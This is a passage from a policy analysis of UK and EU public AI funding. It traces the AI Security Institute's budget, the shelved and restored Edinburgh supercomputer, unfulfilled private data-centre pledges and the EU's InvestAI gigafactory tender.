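The AI Security Institute gives its funding on its website as £66 million "per financial year". At that rate, the original £100 million would last about eighteen months. The figure may be out of date, because the same page places the institute in DSIT, which the government has since disbanded.

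According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the institute's £240 million was part of the £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's AI strategy of January 2025. Adding the two figures would therefore count the institute's money twice. The law firm Pinsent Masons also reported the £240 million among the chancellor's pledges.

Neither report gives the number of years the money covers. If it follows the review's day-to-day budgets, it covers three years from April 2026 and comes to £80 million a year, or 21% more than £66 million. If it follows the capital budgets, it covers four years and comes to £60 million a year, or 9% less. British budgets normally count research and development as capital spending, so four years is more likely. If that is right, the pledge kept the institute's annual funding roughly level in cash but lower after inflation.

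Transformer also seems to have used the £66 million figure when it said that the institute has almost six times CAISI's funding. At $1.33 to the pound, £66 million is $88 million, or 5.9 times CAISI's $15 million, which includes the loan.

### Looking for the spending

The institute was a directorate of DSIT, not a separate agency, so it had no accounts of its own. DSIT's annual report and accounts (2026), which the House of Commons ordered printed on July 14, cover the whole department's outturn for 2025-26, and the spending of such a small directorate is hard to identify in those totals.

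The department's memorandum on its 2025-26 budget, published by UK Parliament, divides a capital budget of £14,486 million among 13 areas, such as the UK Space Agency and the Met Office, but doesn't list the institute separately. The 13 amounts add up to the total within £2 million, and the institute's research money was probably in "Other costs", which came to £966 million. If the institute had left a quarter of its £66 million unspent, the underspend would have been 1.7% of "Other costs" and about 0.1% of the capital budget. An overspend on an unrelated project could easily have hidden it.

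A written parliamentary question or a freedom of information request is more likely to produce a usable figure. In 2024 someone asked DSIT what it had spent on the AI Safety Summit, the two-day international meeting held in November 2023, and the department answered in 18 days. DSIT's *Response* (2024) puts the department's spending at £27.7 million in the 2023-24 financial year, equal to 42% of the institute's later annual budget. The answer does not connect this spending to the taskforce's £100 million, but it shows that DSIT could isolate the cost of one AI project when asked.

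### Staff and pay

Staff growth is better evidence that money arrived. In May 2024, when the government announced the institute's San Francisco office, it said the technical team had over 30 people. The institute's website now lists more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. In October, the AI minister also spoke of "over a hundred" technical experts in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). Because both figures are round minimums, they don't show whether the team grew during 2026.

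The institute could hire these people partly because it paid more than the civil service usually does. Its job advertisements in 2024 and 2025 offered technical staff up to about £145,000 (roughly $193,000), made up of a civil service salary and an allowance for technical skills. That is more than NIST planned to pay for nearly all of CAISI's new technical posts. AI companies pay far more than either, but the institute still recruited senior people who had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Like CAISI, it has had a temporary head. Its website lists Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, as interim director.

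Pay for these staff can't account for the whole budget. With pension contributions and employer taxes, a person at the top of the pay range would cost about £200,000 a year, so a hundred would cost £20 million, or 30% of £66 million. The technical team may be larger than a hundred, but many of its members earn less than the top rate. Most of the money has to go to other staff, computing, contracts and grants, so the institute could have hired everyone it says it did and still underspent by a wide margin.

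### Grants and shared computers

The institute gives some of its budget to outside researchers, and its website mentions more than £15 million in grants. One program, the Challenge Fund, had £5 million for research on subjects such as AI misuse and protecting critical systems from failure, with up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. That would cover 25 projects at the maximum award. An earlier program, the Systemic Safety Grants, had the same limit per project, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

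If the institute paid the whole £15 million out of one year's budget, it would have £51 million left for its own work. If it spread the grants over three years, it would have £61 million left each year. The amount left could be higher still, because the website describes the £15 million as money the institute can "mobilize", which could include contributions from other funders.

Grants add to oversight capacity, but slowly. A university team might develop a better way to detect deception in a model, and the institute could adopt it a year or two later. But if a company offers a new model for testing next week, the institute's ability to test it depends on its own staff and computing.

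The website also advertises priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. The institute shares those machines with other researchers, and the money for them comes from other budgets. Adding their value to the £66 million would overstate the institute's funding more than twentyfold.

### Why the money probably arrived

Without figures for actual spending, nobody can calculate a conversion ratio for the institute. But the UK government announced £100 million for a taskforce in 2023, and it now has a working laboratory, more than a hundred specialists and access to unreleased models. Of the programs considered so far, this one shows the strongest signs that an announcement of money for AI oversight led to real capacity.

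One reason is that ministers had very little to set up, because the taskforce hired people into a department that already had a payroll, a budget and lawyers. The US Commerce Department waited for a new nonprofit, Natcast, to run most of its chip research. The British budget process also helped, because the House of Commons almost never rejects the yearly requests that follow a Spending Review.

The institute also kept its political support after Labour took office in July 2024, even though the new government soon dropped a supercomputer that the Conservatives had promised. When Kyle renamed the institute, he also described its purpose more narrowly. He told Parliament that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias, and he emphasized weapons, cyberattacks and crime. He presented this as a better description of what the team had always done. The narrower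 description probably also made the budget easier to defend, since few politicians oppose research on preventing biological attacks. The institute also has a close link to the prime minister's office through its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who is the prime minister's AI adviser.

The institute's low cost is probably part of the explanation. Its £66 million equals less than half a percent of DSIT's capital budget, so a chancellor looking for savings would gain almost nothing by closing it. But low cost can't be enough, because CAISI is cheaper still and its budget has not grown with its duties.

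Ministers could start the institute quickly because they set it up within a department, without an act of Parliament. But without an act to protect it, a prime minister can move it or break it up as easily as build it up, and in 2026 a new prime minister moved it.

### Which department runs it now

Andy Burnham's new government disbanded DSIT in 2026 and created the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. According to Computer Weekly, the decision led to an urgent question in the House of Lords about science and technology funding during the change. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member, warned that such a reorganization takes 12 months, which he compared to "three generations of frontier AI models". He asked for reassurance that the institute could keep its momentum.

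The institute's own website still describes it as part of DSIT, which no longer exists. The government's page for the AI Security Institute correctly states that it is "part of the Cabinet Office", the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a Cabinet Office press release of October 12, also lists the two as joint publishers. The institute's spending is therefore not in the accounts of the new business department, which took over most of the science budget.

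The move makes the institute's funding for 2026-27 hard to trace. The government asked Parliament for that year's money in April, when the institute was still in DSIT. The transfer should appear in the Supplementary Estimates in February 2027, as a reduction in DSIT's budget and an increase in the Cabinet Office's, which will not be new money. If the same document also includes part of the £120 million, readers will need a breakdown of the Cabinet Office's increase to separate that sum from the transfer.

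When a department takes over a function, accounting rules normally require it to restate its earlier figures as though it had always run that function. This keeps the department's totals comparable from year to year but does not create a separate line for the institute. The institute's move from DSIT to the Cabinet Office may eventually make its spending easier to find, because the Cabinet Office has a far smaller budget.

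### The extra £120 million

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) appeared on October 24, four days before the Budget. It promises "an additional £120 million investment" in the institute for testing, research and technical standards. The sentence gives no time period, although the same announcement gives an annual figure for studying AI's effects on jobs, £10 million a year.

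The possibilities are far apart. The table spreads the £120 million evenly and adds it to the two possible readings of the £240 million.

| Years covered | Extra per year (£ million) | Total, if the base is 60 | Total, if the base is 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 120 | 140 |
| 3 | 40 | 100 | 120 |
| 4 | 30 | 90 | 110 |

On any of these assumptions, the institute's yearly budget would be between 36% and 112% above £66 million. A short period seems more likely than a long one, because existing day-to-day budgets end in March 2029 and HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) schedules the next spending review, which will set the plans after that, for 2027. A careful forecaster might assume £40 million a year until the government gives a schedule.

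"Additional" implies that the £120 million comes on top of the £240 million, for a total of £360 million. Adding £66 million a year to that would count money twice, because the £240 million presumably pays for the annual budget from April 2026. If the government takes the money from another program, it will be new to the institute but not new public spending. EconoTimes' *UK Sets £165 Million AI Biosecurity Plan Ahead of Budget* (2026) noted that the government had not identified any offsetting cuts. In the Budget report, the Treasury describes all the Budget's policies as "fully funded over the forecast", but this refers to the public finances as a whole and does not specify which budget will supply the institute's share.

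According to *Budget 2026*, an article in the newspaper City AM (Koopman, 2026), the chancellor, John Healey, delivered the Budget on October 28, and it included the £120 million. This makes the sum government policy, but none of it should count as available until it appears in the Estimates.

### What the whole package contains

Koopman's headline figure is more than £700 million for "AI safety and British tech firms", and a good deal of that money is for the tech firms. The items in the table come from the Treasury, EconoTimes and Koopman.

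| Item | £ million |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 |
| AI Security Institute | 120 |
| Center to find cyber weaknesses in infrastructure | 70 |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 |
| Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British companies | 60 |
| R&D Procurement Scheme | 60 |
| Local AI partnerships | 30 |
| AI Economics Institute, over three years | 23 |
| Chip design academy | 18 |
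| AI Challenge Prize, initially for health | 15 |
| **Listed on October 24** | **621** |
| National Agentic Security Unit | 40 |
| Cybersecurity for hospitals, schools and councils | 24 |
| **Listed by October 28** | **685** |

The first subtotal matches the one in EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026), and the £415 million in the title is the sum of the first four items. The full list is still at least £15 million short of Koopman's headline figure. The £10 million a year for studying jobs might account for the difference, but EconoTimes noted that the government had not explained how that money relates to the £23 million for the economics institute.

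The institute's £120 million is about a sixth of the headline total. The National Agentic Security Unit also concerns the behavior of AI systems, since its task is to detect and respond to AI agents that operate outside their intended controls. Together the two come to £160 million, or 23% of the funding listed. Most of the other security money is for using AI to defend against hackers and diseases, which is worthwhile but does not help the government judge whether a new model is dangerous. The total also combines a three-year sum with sums that have no stated period, so it can't be converted into a meaningful annual figure.

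### Public money and company credits for biosecurity

The £165 million for biosecurity is all public money. Of this, £100 million is for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and monitor biological threats. The other £65 million is for disease surveillance and for developing treatments and other countermeasures against priority pathogens.

OpenAI and Anthropic have offered the laboratory up to £200 million more in non-cash support. OpenAI's share is £100 million in computing and model credits, according to EconoTimes, and Anthropic's is up to £100 million in credits, access to models and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London company that applies AI to biology, are also research partners, but no sum is stated for either.

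| | Public money (£ million) | Company resources (£ million) | Company share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab | 100 | Up to 200 | Up to 67% |
| Surveillance and countermeasures | 65 | None stated | |
| Whole initiative | 165 | Up to 200 | Up to 55% |

More than half of the biosecurity program's £365 million headline figure would therefore be credits and services, valued by the companies that supply them. At the invented discounts used earlier for American cloud credits, £200 million in credits would replace £63 million of spending. The real discount could be smaller if the laboratory needs a great deal of computing and would have chosen these models anyway. It could be larger because the laboratory's £100 million for staff, equipment and everything else may not pay for enough scientists to use £200 million in credits.

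The offer could also include access that companies don't normally sell. Biologists may need versions of the models without the usual safeguards, which block many questions about dangerous pathogens. It also makes sense for the companies whose products might increase a biological risk to help pay for defenses against it.

The case against accepting the credits is that Britain is also deciding how to oversee the two companies offering them. The AI Security Institute tests the companies' models and depends on their cooperation for access before release. If a public laboratory also comes to rely on their credits, ministers have one more reason to avoid a dispute. The credits go to the laboratory and not to the institute, which limits the problem. The government could reduce it further by publishing the terms, including how long the offers last and whether the companies can withdraw them.

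The Cabinet Office plans to run the laboratory as an independent nonprofit, according to EconoTimes. Government accounts would then probably show the £100 million as grants to the nonprofit, which could hold the cash for months or years before spending it on research. The laboratory's own accounts would have to show when it spent the money, and would be the natural place to report how many of the credits it used.

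## British public computing for AI: canceled, restored and mixed with private pledges

The AI Security Institute advertises priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. HM Treasury's *Autumn Statement 2023* (2023) gives the same figure, "more than £1.5 billion", for the Conservative government's total planned investment in computing. If the institute took its figure from there, most of the money it advertises was planned spending that the next government shelved in August 2024.

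The plans were for an exascale supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh and for the AI Research Resource, a set of supercomputers for researchers in universities, companies and the public sector. An exascale machine can do at least a billion billion calculations a second.

| Item | Planned (£ million) | Decision in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh supercomputer | 800 | Shelved |
| AI Research Resource, existing funding | 300 | Continued |
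| AI Research Resource, expansion | 500 | Shelved |
| Total | 1,600 | 1,300 shelved |

The £300 million survived because the government had already distributed it, according to The Herald. The money paid for machines, and *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) names Dawn at Cambridge and Isambard-AI at Bristol as the first stage and puts the investment in them at £250 million. The other £50 million may be running costs, or the two totals may cover slightly different things.

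### The Edinburgh machine from 2023 to 2025

Jeremy Hunt, then the Conservative chancellor, told Parliament in March 2023 that he was committing "around £900 million" to cover both projects. News reports often date the Edinburgh machine to October 2023, when the government chose the site, and give its cost as £800 million. *Preferred location for new supercomputer announced*, from the national research funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), still gave a joint figure of about £900 million. The machine was supposed to start work in 2025, according to Data Center Dynamics.

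University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh to lead new era of UK supercomputing* described a new £31 million wing of the university's computing facility, already built for the exascale machine. Critics of the cancellation later cited this as money the university had spent because it trusted the government. That may be only partly right. EPCC (2026), the newsletter of the university's supercomputing center, dates the facility's Computer Room 4 to December 2020, more than two years before Hunt's speech. If that room is the £31 million wing, the university built it hoping to win a national machine, before ministers had promised one.

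Labour shelved the £1.3 billion within a month of taking office, as BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* reported. Ten months later, it reversed most of that decision when the June 2025 Spending Review provided up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, according to the UK government's *Scotland to host UK’s national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*. That is 6% less than was planned for the canceled machine, which would have had about the same power.

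### Whether the money had ever existed

Peter Kyle, Labour's science secretary, denied having cut anything. He told a House of Lords committee in November 2024 that "the programme did not exist in the first place", because the Treasury had allocated no funding to it, according to Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024). The Conservative spokesman Alan Mak rejected this and called the project "fully funded". Kyle answered that the Treasury had not sent his department a single letter about it, according to *Oral Answers to Questions* (2025) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament.

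Mak did not name a budget that contained the money. The Conservatives had offered a more specific defense in August 2024, when Andrew Griffith told the BBC that officials had expected DSIT to underspend that year. If so, DSIT could have started paying for the computer with money it already had.

This is compatible with the wording of Feryal Clark, a junior minister, who wrote in Parallel Parliament's *ICT* (2024) that "no new funding was allocated" for the machine, not that no funding existed. But Griffith did not say how large the underspend was, and one year's underspend could not have covered an £800 million project lasting several years. Departments' budgets at the time ran only to March 2025, so the Treasury would have had to promise money for later costs separately. DSIT could have been heading for an underspend in 2024-25 and still have had a £1.3 billion shortfall in its later plans.

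Kyle's version also has a weakness, because the government still chose to shelve the project. He described three choices to the Lords committee: cut £1.3 billion elsewhere in his budget, carry on as though the money existed, or ask the Treasury for it. The Treasury did find £750 million the following summer. The missing allocation made the project easy to shelve, since no budget had to shrink.

The evidence favors Labour on the narrower question of whether anyone had allocated the money, and most of it comes from the Conservative government's own published documents.

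### How an observer in 2023 could have recognized an unfunded commitment

A minister can announce a project before any department has the money for it. The Treasury may later enlarge the department's budget, the department may cut something else, or both may wait for the next Spending Review. Until the department has the money, officials can write plans and choose a site, but they can't pay a supplier. A project can even be in the Budget, the chancellor's policy statement, without being in any department's budget. Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024) records Ian Murray, Labour's Scottish secretary, saying that the Edinburgh machine was in the Budget, "but no money was allocated".

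HM Treasury's *Spring Budget 2023* (2023) contains two warnings. The first is in the sentence promising the £900 million, which makes the investment "subject to the usual business case processes". A business case is a document in which a department must show that a project is affordable and worth its cost. Hunt's "I today commit" sounds firmer, and Computing's *UK pledges £900 million towards exascale supercomputer* reported that the government had "allocated" the money. Times Higher Education's opinion piece *The UK’s lack of long-term vision on supercomputing does not compute* noted the condition at the time.

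The second warning is that the £900 million for computing has no line in the table of costs at the back of the Budget report, though a prize for AI research worth £1 million a year does. The table lists 84 decisions that change government borrowing, including any that raise the total of departments' budgets.

The missing line shows that the Treasury had not added money for the project, so the funding would have to come from existing budgets or a later decision. It doesn't prove that the project was unfunded. In the same Budget, the government promised £2.5 billion over ten years for quantum technology, which has no line either, and part of the £900 million was for the AI Research Resource, which did get its machines.

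On the day of Hunt's speech, a member of Parliament asked which budget the money would come from and requested a timetable. George Freeman, a minister at DSIT, replied a week later that details would follow once the business case process was over (Parallel Parliament's *ICT* (2023)). He said that the first investments would start that year, but he did not name a department or give a timetable for the rest. After the government chose Edinburgh, another member asked how much of the £900 million it had allocated. The answer, also on Parallel Parliament, mentions the preferred site and the Bristol machine but gives no sum. The announcement was many months old by then, and a minister would have had good reason to report an allocation if there had been one.

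The government announced the extra £500 million in November 2023 for the next two financial years, again without giving it a line of its own in the table of costs. One line, for "other previously announced increases to departmental spending", shows £310 million for 2024-25, with no breakdown. Even if all of that had been for computing, which is unlikely, the remaining £190 million would have had no visible source.

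The business case condition is a weak warning sign by itself, because the restored project had one too. In UKRI (2026), a procurement notice first used to seek suppliers in 2025, the timetable depends on DSIT and the Treasury approving the business case, but by then the Spending Review had already provided for the machine. The condition is more worrying when ministers also can't say whose budget the money will come from.

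### The contract and the building now

UKRI will own the new machine, and EPCC will run it. The university has signed a building contract, but UKRI has not yet chosen a supplier for the computer.

| Part of the project | £ million | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer, including tax | 300–330 | Choice of supplier expected in early 2027 |
| Main building contract | 53.6 | Signed; construction under way |
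| Remainder of the maximum | About 366–396 | No contract identified |
| Maximum promised | 750 | |

The identified building contract is 7% of the maximum. Much of the rest is probably for running the machine, since the government promised a "supercomputer service", not just the hardware. Electricity alone could take a large part. The new room will supply 24 megawatts to the computer, and using all of it for a year would cost about £42 million at an assumed price of £200 per megawatt-hour.

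Robertson Construction started work on site in May 2026 and should finish on December 17, 2027, according to the contract notice for the University of Edinburgh's *CR4 Supercomputer Preparation Project*. The builders are extending Computer Room 4, which dates from 2020, and raising its power supply from 6 to 30 megawatts. EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026) reported that they had completed the steel frame by September 22.

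EPCC expects the service to start in the first quarter of 2028, about three years later than originally planned. The schedule is tight because EPCC will have at most three and a half months to finish installing and testing one of Europe's larger computers if the builders hand over the room on the contract's completion date. According to EPCC's *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026), it expected in June to get the building in the autumn of 2027, which would leave more time.

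Outsiders will also find the supplier contract harder to follow than usual. On July 30, 2026, UKRI dropped its planned open tender. After new government guidance on national security, it had concluded that the purchase was exempt from the Procurement Act, which requires public bodies to publish notices at each stage of a purchase. EPCC reports that a procurement began at the end of July anyway and is moving quickly.

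Researchers will have less computing while they wait. UKRI closed ARCHER2, the previous national supercomputer, in November 2026, more than a year before its replacement is due. EPCC's director, Mark Parsons, called the decision inexplicable. Four smaller machines should fill some of the gap, including one at Edinburgh that cost UKRI £19.5 million (University of Edinburgh's *‘Step-change’ for UK’s digital horsepower*). The new machine will rely on graphics processors (GPUs), which are also used to train AI models. Parsons saw one benefit in the delay, which is that scientists have used the extra years to adapt much of their software to GPUs.

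### Twenty times the computing by 2030

In June 2025, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, promised an extra £1 billion to make the AI Research Resource at least twenty times larger by 2030. The £2 billion often cited alongside this promise is the total for the whole AI Opportunities Action Plan, including the AI Security Institute, so adding the two figures risks double counting.

Meeting the target on this budget depends on computing getting cheaper. Dawn and Isambard-AI cost £250 million, so twenty times their capacity would cost £5 billion at the same prices. To add nineteen times the original capacity for £1 billion, the government would have to pay about £53 million for computing that first cost £250 million, a fall of 79%. That is plausible over five or six years, although the £1 billion may also have to cover electricity and staff. The government can make the target easier to meet by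 buying most of the machines near the deadline, when prices are lowest, but researchers would then go without them until 2029 or 2030.

The government could also count the Edinburgh machine toward the twentyfold figure, which would let it reach that figure with less of the £1 billion. DSIT described the machine as working "alongside" the AI Research Resource, but Computer Weekly's *UK government recommits to Edinburgh supercomputer plan with £750m funding pledge* also described it as part of the same network.

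There is still little evidence of progress. The first official evaluation of the AI Research Resource, by the consultancy London Economics, appeared in November 2026. According to Salmon, it covers how the government set up the first machines and their early operation. It will be a useful baseline for the expansion. The £1 billion plan is funded, but researchers cannot yet use the computing it is meant to provide, and figures for its actual spending will probably be as hard to find as the AI Security Institute's.

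In June 2026 Starmer also announced a strategy for "sovereign" computing and £1.1 billion for the chip industry, according to Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026). The chip money is industrial support, and an analyst should not count it as funding for researchers' computing.

### Private data centers that ministers announced

Ministers have also promoted much larger sums that companies said they would spend on data centers. The AI Opportunities Action Plan cited £14 billion of such commitments in January 2025. During President Trump's state visit that September, the government presented a £31 billion package of technology investments, 41 times the maximum funding for the Edinburgh supercomputer.

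In March 2026 the *Guardian* investigated some of these pledges. The findings, as summarized in The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026), mostly concern Nscale, a British data center company. The government had issued a press release about a £1.9 billion investment contract with Nscale, but nobody had signed such a contract. Nscale had said it had bought a site in Loughton, Essex, for a supercomputer that it planned to open by the end of 2026. When the reporter Aisha Down visited, the site was a working scaffolding yard with no sign of construction, and land records still listed another company as the owner.

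DSIT responded that it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments". That is defensible for money that isn't the government's, but hard to reconcile with ministers citing the totals as evidence of success.

| Project | Promise | Position by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nscale in Loughton | 23,040 GPUs by early 2027 | No construction when the *Guardian* visited in March |
| Stargate UK (OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale) | Up to 8,000 GPUs by March 2026, later up to 31,000 | OpenAI paused it in April |
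| Nscale with BT and Nvidia | Up to 14 megawatts at three existing BT sites | Going ahead |

OpenAI blamed the pause on unsettled copyright rules and the price of British industrial electricity, which is about four times the US price. It said it would "continue to explore" the project once conditions improved. No company had applied for planning permission at the main site, near Newcastle, and in July the *Guardian* reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before the announcement. Nscale, meanwhile, put €695 million into supplying 66,000 GPUs to a Microsoft campus in Portugal, so it evidently could pay for a large project and found better terms elsewhere.

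The project that is going ahead has 14 megawatts, more than half of what the Edinburgh computer will have. It had an advantage over the others because BT already owned the buildings. In June 2026 the government announced further pledges from the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company Nebius.

### Why these pledges do not count as public money

It is misleading to call the £1.9 billion a "contract". In an ordinary government contract the state pays a supplier, but here the company would have invested its own money. Even a signed agreement would have added nothing to a public budget. Parliament doesn't vote on such money and no department records it as outturn, so nobody can calculate a conversion ratio for it. The public accounts look the same whether a company builds everything or changes its mind.

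The computing would also have gone to different users. A commercial data center serves paying customers, such as banks or foreign AI companies, while researchers apply for time on Isambard-AI. The state could still benefit by renting some private capacity, but only the rent would count as public spending.

Combining public and private money in one total would hide these changes in public funding. Adding the £31 billion private package to the roughly £1.75 billion of public money promised for Edinburgh and the AI Research Resource gives nearly £33 billion, of which 5% is public. If the government canceled every public machine again, the total would hardly change. The European Union's €200 billion plan also mixes public and private money in its headline figure.

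Private pledges are better listed separately and judged by physical evidence (ownership of the land, planning permission, a grid connection and an order for chips) instead of budget documents. Some of these checks are quick. For example, land records were enough to cast doubt on Nscale's claim to have bought the Loughton site.

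## The European Union's 200 billion euro plan and its earlier targets

At an AI summit in Paris on February 11, 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, launched InvestAI, an initiative to "mobilise" €200 billion for AI. The figure combines public and private money. In EU documents, mobilizing money means bringing about investment by anyone, so venture capital counts the same as money from the EU budget.

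### Who is supposed to pay

In *From Frameworks to Factories*, a study for the think tank Open Future, Warso and Keseru (2026) trace the €200 billion total to von der Leyen's speech. She welcomed a €150 billion pledge from companies and investors and said the EU could "top up" the pledge by €50 billion.

| Payer | Amount | What the announcements settle |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and investors | €150 billion | A pledge, with no published plan for distributing it |
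| InvestAI top-up | €50 billion | Includes €20 billion for very large computing sites |
| – European Investment Bank | Not stated | The bank is a partner |
| – Member states | Not stated | They may contribute, partly from EU regional funds |
| – EU budget | Not stated | Initial money comes from existing programs |

The private pledge, three quarters of the total, comes from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of over 110 organizations led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst. Its members include Airbus, ASML and Siemens. In their pledge letter, the companies urged the EU to postpone parts of the AI Act, its main AI law, for two years. Warso and Keseru interpret the money as conditional on looser regulation, which would make most of the €200 billion a poor sign of oversight capacity.

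It is also unclear how much of the €150 billion would have been invested without the pledge. Participants decide for themselves what to count. ASML reportedly invested €1.3 billion in the French AI company Mistral in September 2025, and nobody outside the group can tell whether such a deal counts toward the pledge or would have happened anyway. Venture capital funding for AI in the EU was €8 billion in 2023, according to OECD figures in Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024). At that rate, investing €150 billion would take about 19 years, though the pledge presumably covers more than venture capital.

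The European Investment Bank belongs to the member states and raises most of the money it lends by selling bonds. Borrowers have to repay the loans, so adding them to grants exaggerates what the public is giving. In December 2025 the bank, its investment fund and the Commission signed a memorandum on financing the computing sites, but the memorandum set no concrete contributions. The bank group also plans €70 billion of financing for technology in 2025–2027, but AI is only one of the priorities, so the full sum is not AI money.

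National contributions can include EU money too. Member states may pay their share of EU computing projects with their cohesion funds, which the EU budget provides for regional development. An analyst who adds a state's contribution to the EU's own would then count some EU money as national.

### How much of the EU's share is new

The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), published on the day of the launch, states that the initial EU funding would come from existing programs, such as Horizon Europe (research grants), Digital Europe (digital technology) and InvestEU. InvestEU is mostly a guarantee. The EU promises to cover some losses so that banks will lend more, and it pays only if investments go wrong.

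On this account, none of the initial EU money was new to the EU budget. Tech Policy Press notes that the Commission had little choice, because it works within a seven-year budget and cannot create extra money for AI on its own. The computing sites would still gain funding, but it would be taken from other work, as with the reused infrastructure money requested for the Genesis Mission.

The legal ceilings give a rough idea of how much money moved. A 2021 regulation allowed up to €3.08 billion of EU money for the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), the partnership that buys supercomputers with the EU and member states. An amendment in January 2026 raised the ceiling by €1.04 billion, to €4.12 billion. Warso and Keseru describe the €4.12 billion as the part of the €200 billion that is "legally committed", but three quarters of it was in the 2021 regulation, long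 before InvestAI, and as they note elsewhere, it covers everything EuroHPC does. A ceiling is also closer to an American authorization than to a signed contract.

That is about half a percent of the €200 billion headline figure. The Commission never said the EU budget would provide the full amount, so the comparison is not a fair measure of broken promises, but it gives a reasonable idea of how little one can infer about EU spending from the headline figure.

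### The gigafactories

The most concrete part of InvestAI is a plan for AI gigafactories, computing sites with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each. That is about four times as many as in each of the AI Factories that EuroHPC is already setting up.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Commission announces a €20 billion fund for four gigafactories |
| June 2025 | Companies and others submit 77 informal proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries |
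| January 2026 | Regulation 2026/150 provides the legal basis |
| July 30, 2026 | EuroHPC invites bids for up to seven sites, due November 12 |
| October 2026 | Deadline moves to December 3 |
| November 5, 2026 | Deadline for one of the two parts of the tender moves to February 4, 2027 |

The first extension came after EuroHPC had received no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids is limited evidence of failure, because the deadline was still three weeks away and bidders for a contract this large have little reason to submit early.

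The second extension gives member states time to finish their budget procedures and submit financial commitments, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). National money was therefore still missing 21 months after the Paris announcement, even though 18 states had signed a joint procurement agreement, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. In her September 2025 speech to the European Parliament, von der Leyen had called the private sector's response "overwhelming". The 77 proposals show interest, but they were informal and did not commit anyone to pay.

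As of December 5, 2026, EuroHPC has not selected any gigafactory sites. One part of the tender closed on December 3, and the other is open for two more months. There is no gigafactory contract without a selected consortium, so the EU has not committed or paid money to any site.

### What the 30 billion euros consists of

By July 2026 the plan had grown from four sites to as many as seven, and from €20 billion to €30 billion. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) reports that about €10 billion would come from the EU and member states and €20 billion from private investors. That €20 billion is the private share alone, unlike the €20 billion fund announced in 2025, which was to mix public and private money.

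The €10 billion in public money can be calculated from the funding limits for each project. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* reports that up to four projects could each receive €500 million from the EU and three larger ones €1 billion each, over two phases. These EU contributions add up to €5 billion. National contributions match the EU's under EuroHPC's rules, which brings the total to €10 billion.

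Only a fifth of the EU's half of the funding is firmly committed. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts that commitment at around €1 billion and notes that member states should match it.

| Source | € billion | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, current budget | About 1 | Available, no contract signed |
| Member states, matching that | About 1 | Some states still arranging it |
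| EU, next long-term budget | Up to 4 | Depends on a budget that starts in 2028 |
| Member states, matching that | Up to 4 | Depends on the EU's share |
| Private investors | 20 or more | Expected |
| Total | About 30 | |

Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the Commission estimated each site would need at least €4–5 billion. Seven sites would cost €28–35 billion, so the €30 billion is a plausible price for the whole program. The first €2 billion of public money, if it all arrives, would cover at most half of one site. Private investors would have to start building before they know whether the larger share of public money will be available.

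EuroHPC JU's press release *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) says openly that "the bulk of the funds" will come from the next long-term budget, so a forecaster who reads past the headline could discount the figure correctly.

Regulation 2026/150 limits the EU's contribution to 17% of a site's capital costs. But under the tender, the EU and member states will mainly be customers, buying computing time from sites that companies own and run. The argument for this design is that a guaranteed buyer makes it easier for a company to borrow. The design also protects the public if a project fails, as long as the contracts require payment only for computing time delivered. The drawback is that the public owns no machine when the contracts end, and a government that wants more computing time later will have to pay again.

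### Commitment and payment in an EU budget line

Line 02 04 03 of the EU budget is called "Artificial Intelligence" and belongs to the Digital Europe program. Like other lines for multi-year projects, it has one amount for commitments and another for payments. Suppose the Commission signs a three-year grant under this line in 2026 for €12 million and pays €3 million at the start, then €3 million at the end of each year's work. (The grant is invented.)

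| Year | New commitment (€ million) | Payments (€ million) | Still owed at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| 2027 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 2028 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2029 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

In 2026, the grant uses €12 million of the budget line's commitments, but only a quarter of that money has been paid out. By 2029, payments from the line are still funding a decision the Commission made under the previous seven-year budget.

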